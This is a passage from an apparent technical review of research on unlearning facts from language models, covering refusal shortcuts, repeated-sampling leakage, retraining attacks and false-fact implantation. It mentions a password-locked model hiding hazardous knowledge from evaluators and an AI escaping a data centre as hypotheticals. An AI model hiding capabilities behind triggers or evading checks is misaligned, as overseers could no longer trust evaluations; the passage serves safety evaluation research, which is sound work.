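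Sun and colleagues describe accuracy on pair 5 as staying close to the original model's, but it rose by 23 points, from 19 right answers out of 39 before the training to 28 afterwards. An old edge left in place would explain steady accuracy but not a rise, since nobody was trying to teach the model true facts. The original model had been confidently wrong on many questions about this pair, and perhaps the false biographies disturbed some older mistake that it had ranked above the truth. Or perhaps the true options were easy to guess once the model stopped favoring its old choices.

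A reference model retrained without data on the ten people would help to decide between these explanations, but none exists, because the people are real and appeared in the original training data. The figure of 20 per cent cannot take its place, because even a model with no knowledge of them could score higher by using hints such as Wattenbach's German surname.

### Yes to everything

Of the yes-or-no questions, 23 asked about something true, such as whether Wattenbach was born in Rantzau. Another 291 used false answers that had appeared in the training biographies, and 231 used false answers that had not.

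The WHP+ model answered yes to all of them, so its accuracy on the true statements was 100 per cent, the same as the original model's. That score alone does not show that the model kept the knowledge, because it also said yes to every false birthplace, and its answers therefore do not distinguish the true one. Sun and colleagues recognise this and call it a shortcut, in which the model says yes whenever the target's name appears.

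The graph did not predict this result. If a yes depends on an edge between Wattenbach and the place named, the model should have agreed with the statements naming Rantzau and the planted places and disagreed with the other 231, for which training had built no edge. Training seems to have taught the model a habit of answering yes to statements about a particular name. The habit grew stronger with more training passages and with a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Across these settings, the share of yes answers had a correlation of 0.84 with how well the model hid the true answers to open-ended questions, so yes-or-no questions could reveal less about the remaining knowledge when WHP+ protected someone's privacy better.

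The entropy of the yes-or-no answer was 0.43 on true statements and 0.46 and 0.48 on the two groups of false ones, which suggests that the model gave "yes" a slightly higher probability when the statement was true. With 23 true statements, a difference that small could easily be noise.

### DF-MCQ: training towards equal probabilities

Sun and colleagues propose an alternative called DF-MCQ, short for distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions. They sample 20 passages about the target from the model itself, then have a language model turn each passage into multiple-choice questions, for a total of 300 to 400 per person. The training pushes the probabilities of all the option letters towards the same value, so nobody has to mark the right answers. Generating the questions took about ten minutes per person on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and the training took another fifteen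 minutes per pair.

Let $p_\theta(\cdot|x)$ be the model's distribution over the option letters for question $x$, let $p_0(\cdot|x)$ be the original model's distribution, and let $u$ give every letter the same probability. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \sum_i D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x_i)\,\|\,u\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x_j)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot|x_j)\big),$$

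where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that WHP+ also uses. The first sum runs over questions about the targets. The second runs over questions about 100 celebrities and keeps the model's answers there as they were, since otherwise the model could learn to give flat probabilities to every question it receives. Training minimises the two losses together.

The table gives the results on Llama. The yes-or-no figures for DF-MCQ come from prompts that required a yes or no, because the model otherwise tended to refuse.

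| Measure | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals to open-ended questions | 0% | 9.23% | 92.72% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 74.26% | 36.73% | 18.86% |
| Multiple-choice entropy (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Yes to true statements | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Yes to false statements from the WHP+ biographies | 30.4% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Yes to other false statements | 47.7% | 100% | 65.5% |
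| Multiple-choice accuracy on neighbouring facts | 76.73% | 73.08% | 63.19% |

When asked about Wattenbach's position at Berlin, the DF-MCQ model replied that it couldn't find any information on a person of that name. It could still correctly answer where Rantzau was. Sun and colleagues conclude from the refusals and the flat probabilities together that the method removes knowledge.

### Whether the fact is gone

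The entropy of 1.61 is weaker evidence than it looks. For five options, each with a target probability of one fifth, the forget loss works out as

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1/5} = \ln 5 + \sum_i p_i \ln p_i = \ln 5 - H(p).$$

Minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising the entropy $H(p)$, so Sun and colleagues trained the model on the same quantity they used to evaluate it. The test questions differed from the training questions, so the result shows that the flatness carries over to new questions about the same people, but it can't show why the probabilities are flat.

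Sun and colleagues treat a refusal as a sign that the model doesn't recognise the target's name, because an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) usually says so when it doesn't. However, they partly selected for a high refusal rate. After each round of training, they asked the model for a passage about the target, and they adjusted the learning rate so that it would refuse. This makes the refusals less impressive than they first look, even though the training data contain none. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba, the refusal rate was 88.17 per cent, and they had to train more parameters to obtain it.

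Sun and colleagues also argue that, because the model puts nearly all of its probability on the option letters in a multiple-choice question, evening out the letters flattens the whole output. They think the easiest way for training to do this is to remove the knowledge, but there may be an easier one. Training could teach the later layers to even out the letters whenever one of the target's names appears, while the earlier layers still compute the birthplace. The retain loss wouldn't prevent this, because it penalises changes only in answers about other people. Kaleem built small models with frozen lower layers to be in roughly this state, and this didn't show in their answers. Sun and colleagues ran neither a relearning test nor a test of the hidden states, which are the obvious ways to check for it. They also trained with LoRA, which adds new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

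The damage to neighbouring facts suggests that the training changed how the model handles multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about things mentioned on the targets' Wikipedia pages, such as the villages and institutions, dropped by 13.5 points, and by almost 22 for the second pair. On open-ended questions about the same material, the model scored 60.53, slightly above the original's 59.62. So the neighbouring facts were still in the model, but the training had made them harder to retrieve in the format it used. Sun and colleagues call this a slight shortcut. The training may have affected the facts about the targets in the same way, which would make the low multiple-choice accuracy weaker evidence of unlearning than it seems.

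The best evidence in their favour is that the effect appears in formats DF-MCQ never used in training. The yes-or-no results can be read as a gap between how often a model answers yes to true statements and how often it answers yes to false ones. That gap was between 52 and 70 points for the original model, zero for WHP+, and between 12 and 20 points for DF-MCQ. The DF-MCQ model therefore still favoured true statements, though far less than the original did.

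This lean may not be real, because with 23 true statements a single answer moves the rate by more than four points, and the sampling error is around nine. In a second comparison, Sun and colleagues split the false statements by whether the answer had been an option in DF-MCQ's training questions. The model said yes to 77.6 per cent of the true statements, 74.5 per cent of the false statements whose answers had been options, and 69.4 per cent of the other false statements, so the gap nearly closes on these sets. The yes-or-no results rule out strong, easily reached knowledge of the kind the original model had, but they don't show whether a small amount remains.

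### Where the label fits badly

Sun and colleagues call NPO an early form of obfuscation, but their review of earlier work lists it under optimisation-based methods, which they separate from obfuscation-based ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as its setting $\beta$ approaches zero. Sun and colleagues don't count gradient ascent as obfuscation, so if their label were right, NPO would change category as $\beta$ changed.

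The experiments don't support the label either. NPO cut the ROUGE-L score on the targets only to 35.23, and it damaged answers about other people, where the score fell to 76.85. Sun and colleagues therefore left it out of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests, which were supposed to identify obfuscation.

DF-MCQ is arguably closer to obfuscation than NPO is, judging by what the training adds. Its target distribution gives each of four wrong birthplaces a probability of 0.2, so if one starts at 0.025, training raises its probability eightfold. Unlike in WHP+, no text in the training data asserts that Wattenbach was born in Vienna. But DF-MCQ's loss still refers to wrong answers, which NPO's does not.

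Sun and colleagues concede that there is "no clear boundary" between obfuscation and unlearning, pointing to the 9.23 per cent of questions that the WHP+ model refused to answer. They argue that with enough different false biographies, dropping the old fact during training would become easier than memorising every alternative, and obfuscation would turn into removal. An open-ended question has too many possible answers for anyone to cover, and DF-MCQ avoids this problem by offering only a few. On this view, the two methods differ in how evenly they spread the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' finding that more borrowed names made the probabilities flatter fits the idea, but it too describes only the model's outputs.

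### Formats the training did not use

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied the effect of format on a larger scale in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. They used 200 well-known people and tested each unlearned model with ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, and questions where the model must spell out the answer one character at a time. They measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

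Refusal training, one of the methods, teaches the model to answer questions about the target with phrases such as "I don't know". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58.12 per cent on ordinary questions, the format used in training, but by only 34.03 per cent on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 5.67 per cent on multiple choice. NPO, which trained on running text about the target, lowered the probability by 46.81 per cent on ordinary questions and 19.63 per cent on multiple choice.

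Ye and colleagues attribute the NPO figures to what the training penalised. It made the token "1947" less probable after text about Stephen King's birth, but it did not penalise the letter A, which the model may use to give the answer 1947 in a multiple-choice question. Spelling questions also avoid the penalised token, and the reduction on those was 17.33 per cent.

The percentages are not strictly comparable between formats, because even a model without the relevant knowledge gives the right letter some probability, whereas the probability it gives a specific name or date can fall almost to zero. This doesn't explain the poor result for refusal training, which left the probability of the right letter at 67.43 per cent, barely below the original 71.48. Refusal training also halved the probability of correct answers to ordinary questions about people the model was meant to remember. Ye and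 colleagues saw the model refuse questions unrelated to the targets, so part of what it had learned was to refuse questions in that format.

Their own method redirects the whole concept. They record the activity inside one layer when the model reads "Stephen King", then alter that layer's weights so that this activity produces the hidden state for another person, for example "Donald Trump". The change takes seconds and needs no training. It reduced the probability of the correct answer by 71.47 per cent on ordinary questions, but by only 24.50 per cent on multiple choice and 28.72 per cent on spelling questions, so its effect still depends heavily on how the question is asked.

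The idea resembles a shortcut that Eldan and Russinovich rejected, which was to make a model treat "Harry" as "Jon". It keeps the model from connecting the name to the facts but does not try to change the facts themselves. A question that identifies King by his novels instead of his name could get around it.

### Asking the same question 128 times

A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Most unlearning tests switch this off and always take the most probable token, which hides any answer that is merely in second place. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens when somebody keeps asking. If $S_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how much the $j$-th reply gives away, then

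$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right],$$

the expected score of the most revealing reply among $k$. When the score can only be 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one reply contains the forgotten answer. An answer that turns up in 2 per cent of replies would appear at least once in 64 attempts with a probability of about 73 per cent.

The main experiment used a small Llama model with a billion weights that had to forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. A second model decided whether each reply implied the true answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 replies per question and calculated the scores from those:

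| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues overstate their result when they take the climbing scores as proof that almost all current methods fail to forget. The retrained reference in the second row was not trained on text about these authors, yet by guessing it also produced the right answer to most questions within 128 attempts. In a similar test on news articles, one question asked for the number that would replace 666 on the bus route to Hel in Poland. A model retrained without the article gave the correct number, 669, in one of its 64 replies.

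Leakage has to be judged against that reference. NPO closes about 69 per cent of the gap between the original model and the retrained one with one reply per question, and about 53 per cent with 128 replies. Repeated sampling therefore exposes knowledge that a single answer hides, but less than one would infer from the raw figure of 0.745.

The methods in the two lowest rows also do poorly in this comparison. BLUR-NPO, a variant that treats forgetting and retaining as nested problems, scores below the retrained model. RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues designed, collects the model's own revealing replies after each round of training and adds them to the forget set. It brings leakage close to zero and keeps the retained knowledge intact, which is attractive if the only aim is to keep the answer from appearing. But a model that didn't know the facts would guess many of them by luck, and RULE's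 model almost never does. Someone with a short list of plausible answers could try to identify the correct one by looking for the answer the model never gives.

The amount of information that leaks depends on the sampling settings, especially top-p, which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set top-p to 0.2, further attempts revealed almost nothing more, even with a high temperature setting. A company that runs the model on its own servers can fix these settings, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can change them.

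So the refusal rate for DF-MCQ doesn't show what a persistent user would obtain. Results on WMDP, the test set on dangerous knowledge, give another reason to be cautious about refusals. Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to its questions, and an NPO model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time. When they asked the model to answer in its own words, it produced gibberish.

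### Refusing with every fact in place

The most direct evidence about refusal comes from Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*. They worked with models that take images and text, and with invented people, each with a face and a biography. On 120 questions about people to be forgotten, they made an ordinary model refuse in two ways without changing its weights.

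The simpler way was to add an instruction after the question to reply "I don't know", which the model did every time. The other was steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states while the model runs. For this vector, Chen and colleagues used the average difference, over 32 questions, between the hidden states when the model was told to answer and when it was told to refuse. They added it at the last layer. The steered model refused 92.5 per cent of the questions, almost exactly the rate that Sun and colleagues report for DF-MCQ. Since no weights had changed, the model still had all the knowledge.

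Chen and colleagues then required the models to choose a letter from A to D. The steered model was right 45.83 per cent of the time and the instructed one 43.33 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A forced choice can therefore expose knowledge behind a refusal, but not all of it. The same model scored 64.17 per cent without steering or instruction, so it lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing although no knowledge had been removed. This weakens the case for treating low multiple-choice accuracy as evidence of removal, including the drop from 74.26 to 36.73 per cent under WHP+ and the 18.86 per cent under DF-MCQ.

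Their own method trains refusal and forgetting separately. One loss teaches the model to say it lacks the information, and another, adapted from NPO, lowers the probability of the specific words that reveal the answer. When they left out the second loss, an automated judge still found the model's refusals convincing, scoring them 4.10 out of 5, but the model's forced-choice accuracy was 50 per cent. With both losses, its accuracy was 15.83 per cent.

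A score so far below 25 per cent could mean that the model has learned to avoid the correct answer, which would reveal as much as choosing it. Chen and colleagues checked by ranking the four options by probability. The correct answer came first in 15.83 per cent of cases, second and third in 30 per cent each, and last in 24.17 per cent, so always picking the least probable option would do no better than chance. When they rotated the order of the options, accuracy was 27.71 per cent. Ranking is a more thorough test than accuracy or entropy. Sun and colleagues did not report it for DF-MCQ, whose nearly equal probabilities could still be ordered in a way that reveals the correct answer.

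One result from Chen and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that the preference for the true answer is really gone under the tests they ran. They held back a set of reworded questions with altered photographs of the same people. The trained model, free to refuse, gave the correct answer 5 per cent of the time on the original versions and 40 per cent on the altered ones, against 60.83 per cent before unlearning.

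## Retraining on some forgotten facts to see whether others return

Chen and colleagues' steered model showed that asking a question in a new format doesn't always bring out a fact that is still in the weights. A more forceful test is to briefly retrain the unlearned model and see which facts return.

Training also teaches a model new facts, which is why Lynch and colleagues' fine-tuning of the Harry Potter model was so hard to interpret. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues find the same problem in other tests, some of which introduce substantial new information.

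Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by dividing the facts to be forgotten into two groups, T and V, chosen so that nobody could work out V from T. The developer unlearns both groups. The tester then retrains the model on T alone and asks about V. If the model now does well on V, it can't have learned the answers from the retraining, so they must have stayed in the weights after the unlearning.

### Facts that give nothing away about each other

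The dataset includes the facts that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Learning the second date doesn't help anyone work out the first. Suppose an unlearned model gets both wrong, and a tester retrains it on Pac-Man and hundreds of similar facts, but not on Juan Carlos. If the model then answers 1975, and does equally well on many other facts left out of the retraining, luck is not a plausible explanation.

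The facts in V can return because the unlearning covered both groups. It may have taught the model a general behavior, such as avoiding the correct year when asked for a date. Retraining on T undoes that behavior, so the answers in V return along with those in T. If the unlearning had removed the facts, undoing the behavior would only make the model guess on V.

The argument requires the facts to be independent, meaning that it must be practically impossible to guess any one of them from the others and the rest of the training data. For example, T could not include the death of the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco, because it could be guessed from Juan Carlos's succession two days later. When the facts are independent, the tester can retrain on hundreds of them and try many settings without teaching the model any of V.

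Deeb and Roger describe the test as a contest between a developer and an attacker. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $U_{T\cup V}$ for an unlearning method applied to both groups, the developer wants to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\max_{\text{Attack}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right].$$

The average is over random splits of the facts, and the attack may use only the weights and T. High accuracy on V means that the weights and the facts still have high mutual information. Retraining is one possible attack, so its result is a lower bound on what a better attacker could recover.

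### The four datasets

The Years dataset contains major events of the twentieth century and their dates. The wrong options are close to the right one (1971, 1973 and 1978 for the question about Juan Carlos), so knowing the rough period helps little.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on school, university and professional subjects. Deeb and Roger sorted its 58 subsets into ten categories. They used four for T, one for V and the other five as the retain set, so T and V come from different subjects.

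WMDP-Deduped is a reduced version of WMDP. Many of the original questions overlap. For example, two almost identically worded questions are about the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Others test a skill, such as working out which inputs make code return a given number. Deeb and Roger filtered out both kinds with keyword matching and a measure of similarity, leaving 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. The filter was so strict that most of the discarded questions were not really duplicates.

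Random Birthdays pairs randomly generated names with random birth years, such as Aidan Li and 1965. The random pairing makes these facts independent of each other, but no model had been trained on them, so Deeb and Roger first had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning. The model had already learned the facts in the other three datasets during pretraining, the original training on enormous amounts of text.

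They split each dataset into five parts of 157 facts, using four parts (628 facts) as T and one as V. GPT-4o rewrote every question as plain sentences for the unlearning. The retraining and the final test used questions with four options.

### The unlearning and the retraining

Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and a method called random incorrect answers (RIA) to Llama 3 8B. RIA is the simplest form of knowledge addition. It trains the model on a sentence asserting each wrong option. To make the model forget that Juan Carlos became king in 1975, RIA trains it on sentences saying that he became king in 1971, in 1973 and in 1978, and the loss never penalises the correct year.

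For the main comparison, Deeb and Roger chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent.

They then retrained each model on T for six passes at each of six learning rates and kept the best accuracy on V. They repeated this with a different part of the data as V and averaged the two results, with a sampling error of at most about 5.5 percentage points either way. Keeping the best score makes sense for imitating a determined attacker, but it also favours lucky guesses, so even a model without the facts may seem to score above chance.

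### What came back

The main measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

Both models receive the retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format should largely cancel out.

Gradient difference and RMU had lowered accuracy considerably before the retraining, and RIA had lowered it less. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method on all three datasets of pretrained facts, but that includes answers a model could get by guessing. If the original model scores 65 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of about 57. Guessing alone gives 25, so the retrained model has 32 of the original's 40 points above chance, or about 80 per cent, which means that most of the knowledge was still in the weights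 after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain term had kept the methods from fully removing the facts. They weakened that term in RMU until the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, no better than guessing, but retraining still brought accuracy on the Years facts back to a high level. Even when the methods used no retain term, retraining often restored the forgotten facts, so the methods had failed to remove them even with no limit on damage to the rest of the model.

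Damage to the model can also make the test harder to interpret, because a model that can hardly answer anything may fail to recover a fact for reasons unrelated to removal. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three severely damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained at most 1.2 points on the forgotten material. Gradient ascent did similar damage to Zephyr-7B, a different open model, but retraining raised its general accuracy from 26 to 55 per cent, and it regained 17 points on the forgotten material.

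### Reruns with other models and methods

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, repeated the test on all four datasets and added NPO. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a newer Llama and filtered versions of the questions. These are the accuracies on Years:

| Rerun | Method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining on T |
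|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gradient difference | 63.2% | 25.9% | 68.3% |
| | RMU | 63.2% | 24.2% | 68.3% |
| | RIA | 63.2% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| | NPO | 63.2% | 26.5% | 67.7% |
| | KUnBR | 63.2% | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |

Some scores end up higher than the original model's, probably because the original model was scored before any retraining. The established methods, including NPO, all looked successful until the retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports the same pattern on three models, where the methods that had seemed best before retraining declined the most after it.

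Recovery was less complete for an NPO model in Guo and colleagues' rerun on MMLU, whose score returned to only 38.8 per cent, compared with 54.7 originally. But the model scored zero on separate tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, so it is a poor example of successful removal.

KUnBR is Guo and colleagues' own method. They think ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers" that block the old answers, while the knowledge survives in other layers. Their method finds groups of layers where the forget set produces large gradients and puts them into a copy of the original model. It then freezes everything else and unlearns again, so that no other layer can learn to block the answers. After retraining, this model scored 36 per cent on Years, far below the others. The result depends heavily on how many groups there are and how many of them the method treats. On Years, different choices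 led to final scores between 15.2 and 50 per cent.

Other papers have varied the test. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports substantial recovery of the remaining facts after a smaller Llama was retrained on 10 or 30 per cent of the forget set. The two sets of facts did not overlap, but that alone doesn't make them independent. *RepSelect* (2026) keeps the independence condition, divides the facts in half and measures the probability of the correct answer. This measure can detect a partial return too small to change which option the model chooses.

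### The birthdays that did not come back

Random Birthdays gave a different result. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35 per cent for gradient difference and RIA.

A model that guesses gets 25 per cent of four-option questions right. Llama models fine-tuned on this dataset answer nearly every question correctly (99.3 per cent in Guo and colleagues' rerun), so guessing alone gives a recovery rate of about 25 per cent. A rate of 35 per cent therefore does not imply that a third of the knowledge survived.

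A control gives a better estimate of the floor. Deeb and Roger took a model with no earlier training on the birthdays, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2 per cent. This is a little above chance, perhaps because they kept the best of many scores. Dividing 31.2 by 99.3 gives a recovery rate of about 31 per cent for a model with no knowledge of V.

A recovery rate just under 35 per cent corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 34.8 per cent, which is 3.6 points above the control and within sampling error. The models treated with gradient difference and RIA were therefore not measurably more accurate on the birthdays in V than a model that had never seen them. For RIA, training on false answers left no detectable knowledge for the retraining to recover, although the same method had failed on facts from pretraining.

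Deeb and Roger initially reported the opposite. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced the repeated names, and the recovery under gradient difference and RIA mostly disappeared. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates mattered so much, since a second entry for the same name gave a different year.

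Guo and colleagues' rerun doesn't fit the corrected result well. Gradient difference lowered their Llama's accuracy on the birthdays only to 64.9 per cent, and RIA only to 61.7. Retraining then raised the scores to 80.2 and 73.8. These two cases are weak evidence about removal because the model forgot so little in the first place. Gradient ascent conflicts more clearly with the corrected result, because it lowered accuracy to 23.5 per cent and retraining restored it to 87.2. On Zephyr, gradient difference and RIA did better, ending at 46.5 and 47.5 per cent. So fine-tuned facts seem removable under some conditions, but not reliably.

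Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which further training can easily reverse. Facts from pretraining also have more connections. The Spanish accession may have appeared in hundreds of training documents, in different words and alongside related events, whereas Aidan Li's birth year has no links to anything else. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for models that handle both images and text. It compares real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. Knowledge of the invented people and landmarks, which came from fine-tuning, collapsed much faster during unlearning. However, we can't infer from the speed of forgetting how much would return under retraining.

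In a companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger warns that tests on fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is, though he notes that this warning rests on a single dataset. If he is right, many published successes on TOFU are weak evidence that unlearning works on hazardous knowledge a model learned in pretraining.

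A major advantage of using fine-tuned facts is that researchers can run the same test on a reference model that never learned them. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) applies the same retraining to the unlearned models and to a model trained only on the retain set. This reference model stayed poor at reproducing the forgotten answers throughout, so when an unlearned model improves much more, leftover knowledge is the likely cause. For Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, no version of Llama without the facts exists, so Deeb and Roger had to rely on choosing questions with little in common.

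### Hiding facts on purpose

Failing to recover the birthdays would mean little if the test were bad at finding them, so Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were still present.

They first froze the second half of the layers and trained the first half on the birthdays until the model reached 98 per cent accuracy. Then they froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second. Any forgetting therefore had to come from the upper layers, as in Kaleem's later models with frozen lower layers.

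Deeb and Roger also made the hiding selective. The retain set consisted of other invented people and their birthdays, so a model that stopped answering all questions about birth years would have done badly on it. After many attempts, they obtained a model with 35 per cent accuracy on the forget set and 82 per cent on the retain set.

Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83 per cent. This case is a positive control, meaning that the right result is known in advance and the test should find it. It uses the same kind of facts and the same unlearning method as the case where recovery failed. The low recovery on Random Birthdays therefore can't be because retraining is generally unable to restore fine-tuned birthdays.

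The control also shows that the test can miss some of the knowledge still in a model. If a model without the knowledge would score 31.2 per cent, retraining restored about 78 per cent of the original model's advantage over that score, even though the first half of the layers had not changed. Deeb and Roger also doubt whether the result carries over to facts hidden in less artificial ways.

### Why a failed recovery doesn't prove removal

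If an unlearning method hid each fact with a separate block in a different part of the model, retraining on Pac-Man's date would remove the block on that date but leave the one on Juan Carlos in place. Deeb and Roger give this as a case where their test would fail to detect knowledge that is still in the weights.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, tried to produce something close to it. They suppose that ordinary unlearning creates one shared "inhibitor" that suppresses the whole forget set, so that retraining on any part of it releases everything. Their method divides the forget set into groups A, B and C and works in stages:

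1. Unlearn A while retaining B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while retaining C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The first stage forces the model to develop an inhibitor for A alone, and retraining on C later should leave that inhibitor intact.

With RMU on WMDP, layering prevented recovery in only one direction. After retraining on multiple-choice questions from C, the ordinary RMU model scored 43 per cent on A, while the layered model scored 26 per cent, close to chance. But retraining the layered model on A raised its score on C to 50 per cent. The same model could therefore pass or fail the test depending on which facts the tester had for retraining.

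The format of the retraining also mattered. When Qian and colleagues retrained the layered model on ordinary text about C instead of questions, its score on A rose from 26 to 36 per cent. This suggests that the weights still held knowledge despite the near-chance result. However, they had divided WMDP at random, so the longer texts may also have taught the model something about A.

They also reproduced the basic effect in two toy models. The first is a classifier with 145 parameters that separates clusters of points from a uniform background. After it had unlearned groups A and B, relearning B restored 93 per cent of the accuracy on A. The recovery was much weaker when the groups were far apart, so some of it probably came from overlap between them, which the independence condition is meant to exclude. The second is a tiny language model with a three-token alphabet, in which relearning restored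 73 per cent of the accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues explain the easy recovery differently. The hidden states that a model computes for the forget set vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly shifts the states along the dominant directions. T and V have these directions in common, so retraining on T reverses the shift for V too, often by more than 90 per cent. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change along direction $k$ that $T_r$ steps of retraining reverse is roughly

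$$1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 T_r},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time retraining has undone 90 per cent of the change along the high-variance direction, it has undone only about 2 per cent of the change along the other.

Xiao and colleagues defend against this by leaving the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. The strongest version builds on *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which filters the gradients in a similar way and reports good resistance even to 100 passes of retraining. On Years, their combined method lowered accuracy from 68.4 to 25.9 per cent, and retraining raised it only to 30.9. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by little more than a point.

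These models behave almost as expected if the facts were gone. But according to the formula, more retraining would eventually reverse changes along minor directions, though slowly. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited retraining couldn't reliably reverse these changes, because the signals from different examples cancel out. If they are right, another kind of attack might still recover facts that retraining can't. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes such a case in image classifiers, where ordinary fine-tuning failed to bring back the forgotten classes but an attack designed around the way the model grouped its images succeeded.

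Developers can also make a model hard to retrain. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's hidden states for harmful text. Retraining recovered the knowledge once they had searched widely enough for a suitable learning rate. Roger thinks no defence of this kind will work against an attacker with the weights and decent resources, and his confidence in the retraining test depends on this. If such a defence did work, a developer could build a model that revealed hazardous facts only after a secret password, and retraining without the password would fail to recover those facts even though they were still in the weights.

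### Skills, cost and how much removal safety needs

The test only works for knowledge that comes in separate pieces. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example of a skill that is hard to divide into independent halves, since practice on one set of problems also helps with others. Roger is more optimistic in his post. Writing Python depends on knowing its syntax and certain common patterns, and he thinks developers could remove these much as they would remove facts. Someone would still have to show that the missing patterns couldn't be inferred from the remaining ones.

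It is also more expensive than asking questions, since every unlearned model needs several rounds of retraining at different settings.

Like Ren and colleagues, Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing information from a model. They still prefer removal to making the information hard to reach, because nobody can test every jailbreak and researchers have overestimated such protection before.

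## Implanting false facts thoroughly

Deeb and Roger trained models on random incorrect answers, but most facts from pretraining remained recoverable. Training on random answers is a crude way to teach a falsehood because the training sentences contradict one another. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger still considers teaching false facts one of the promising ways to remove knowledge, if done properly.

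Roger imagines a developer who rewrites documents about a dangerous subject to include false information, then trains a model on them. If the training works well enough, the model can't tell which of its facts on the subject are true. He thinks that, for anyone who wants to misuse those facts, this is almost as bad as having none. His example is an AI system that tries to hack its way out of a data centre when 90 per cent of the software vulnerabilities it has learned are fake. Trying a fake one would probably expose it.

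### What the falsehoods have to achieve

Suppose Wattenbach has five possible birthplaces, and training implants Berlin so convincingly that nothing in the weights favours it over Rantzau or Rantzau over it. An investigator can still rule out the other three places, which reduces the uncertainty from ln 5 (about 1.61 nats) to ln 2 (about 0.69). The weights therefore still contain about 0.92 nats of information about the birthplace. To reduce the mutual information to zero, training must make all five places look equally true.

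Implanting one convincing falsehood per fact therefore doesn't remove the knowledge, but it might be enough for safety. If a recipe has ten steps and the model has learned two equally credible versions of each, there are 1,024 possible recipes, and perhaps only one works.

The falsehoods also have to be unpredictable. A commenter on Roger's post considers replacing every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. An attacker who noticed the pattern could reverse the answers to recover the originals, so the weights would have lost no information about the books, even though the model no longer asserted anything true about them. Reversal works best for facts with two possible answers, because the false answer then identifies the true one. If the developer had picked Wattenbach's false birthplace at random from the four wrong ones, and the true one had really been removed from the weights, reversing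 the answer would only rule out one place. The weights would then carry about 0.22 of the original 1.61 nats.

### Documents from a false world

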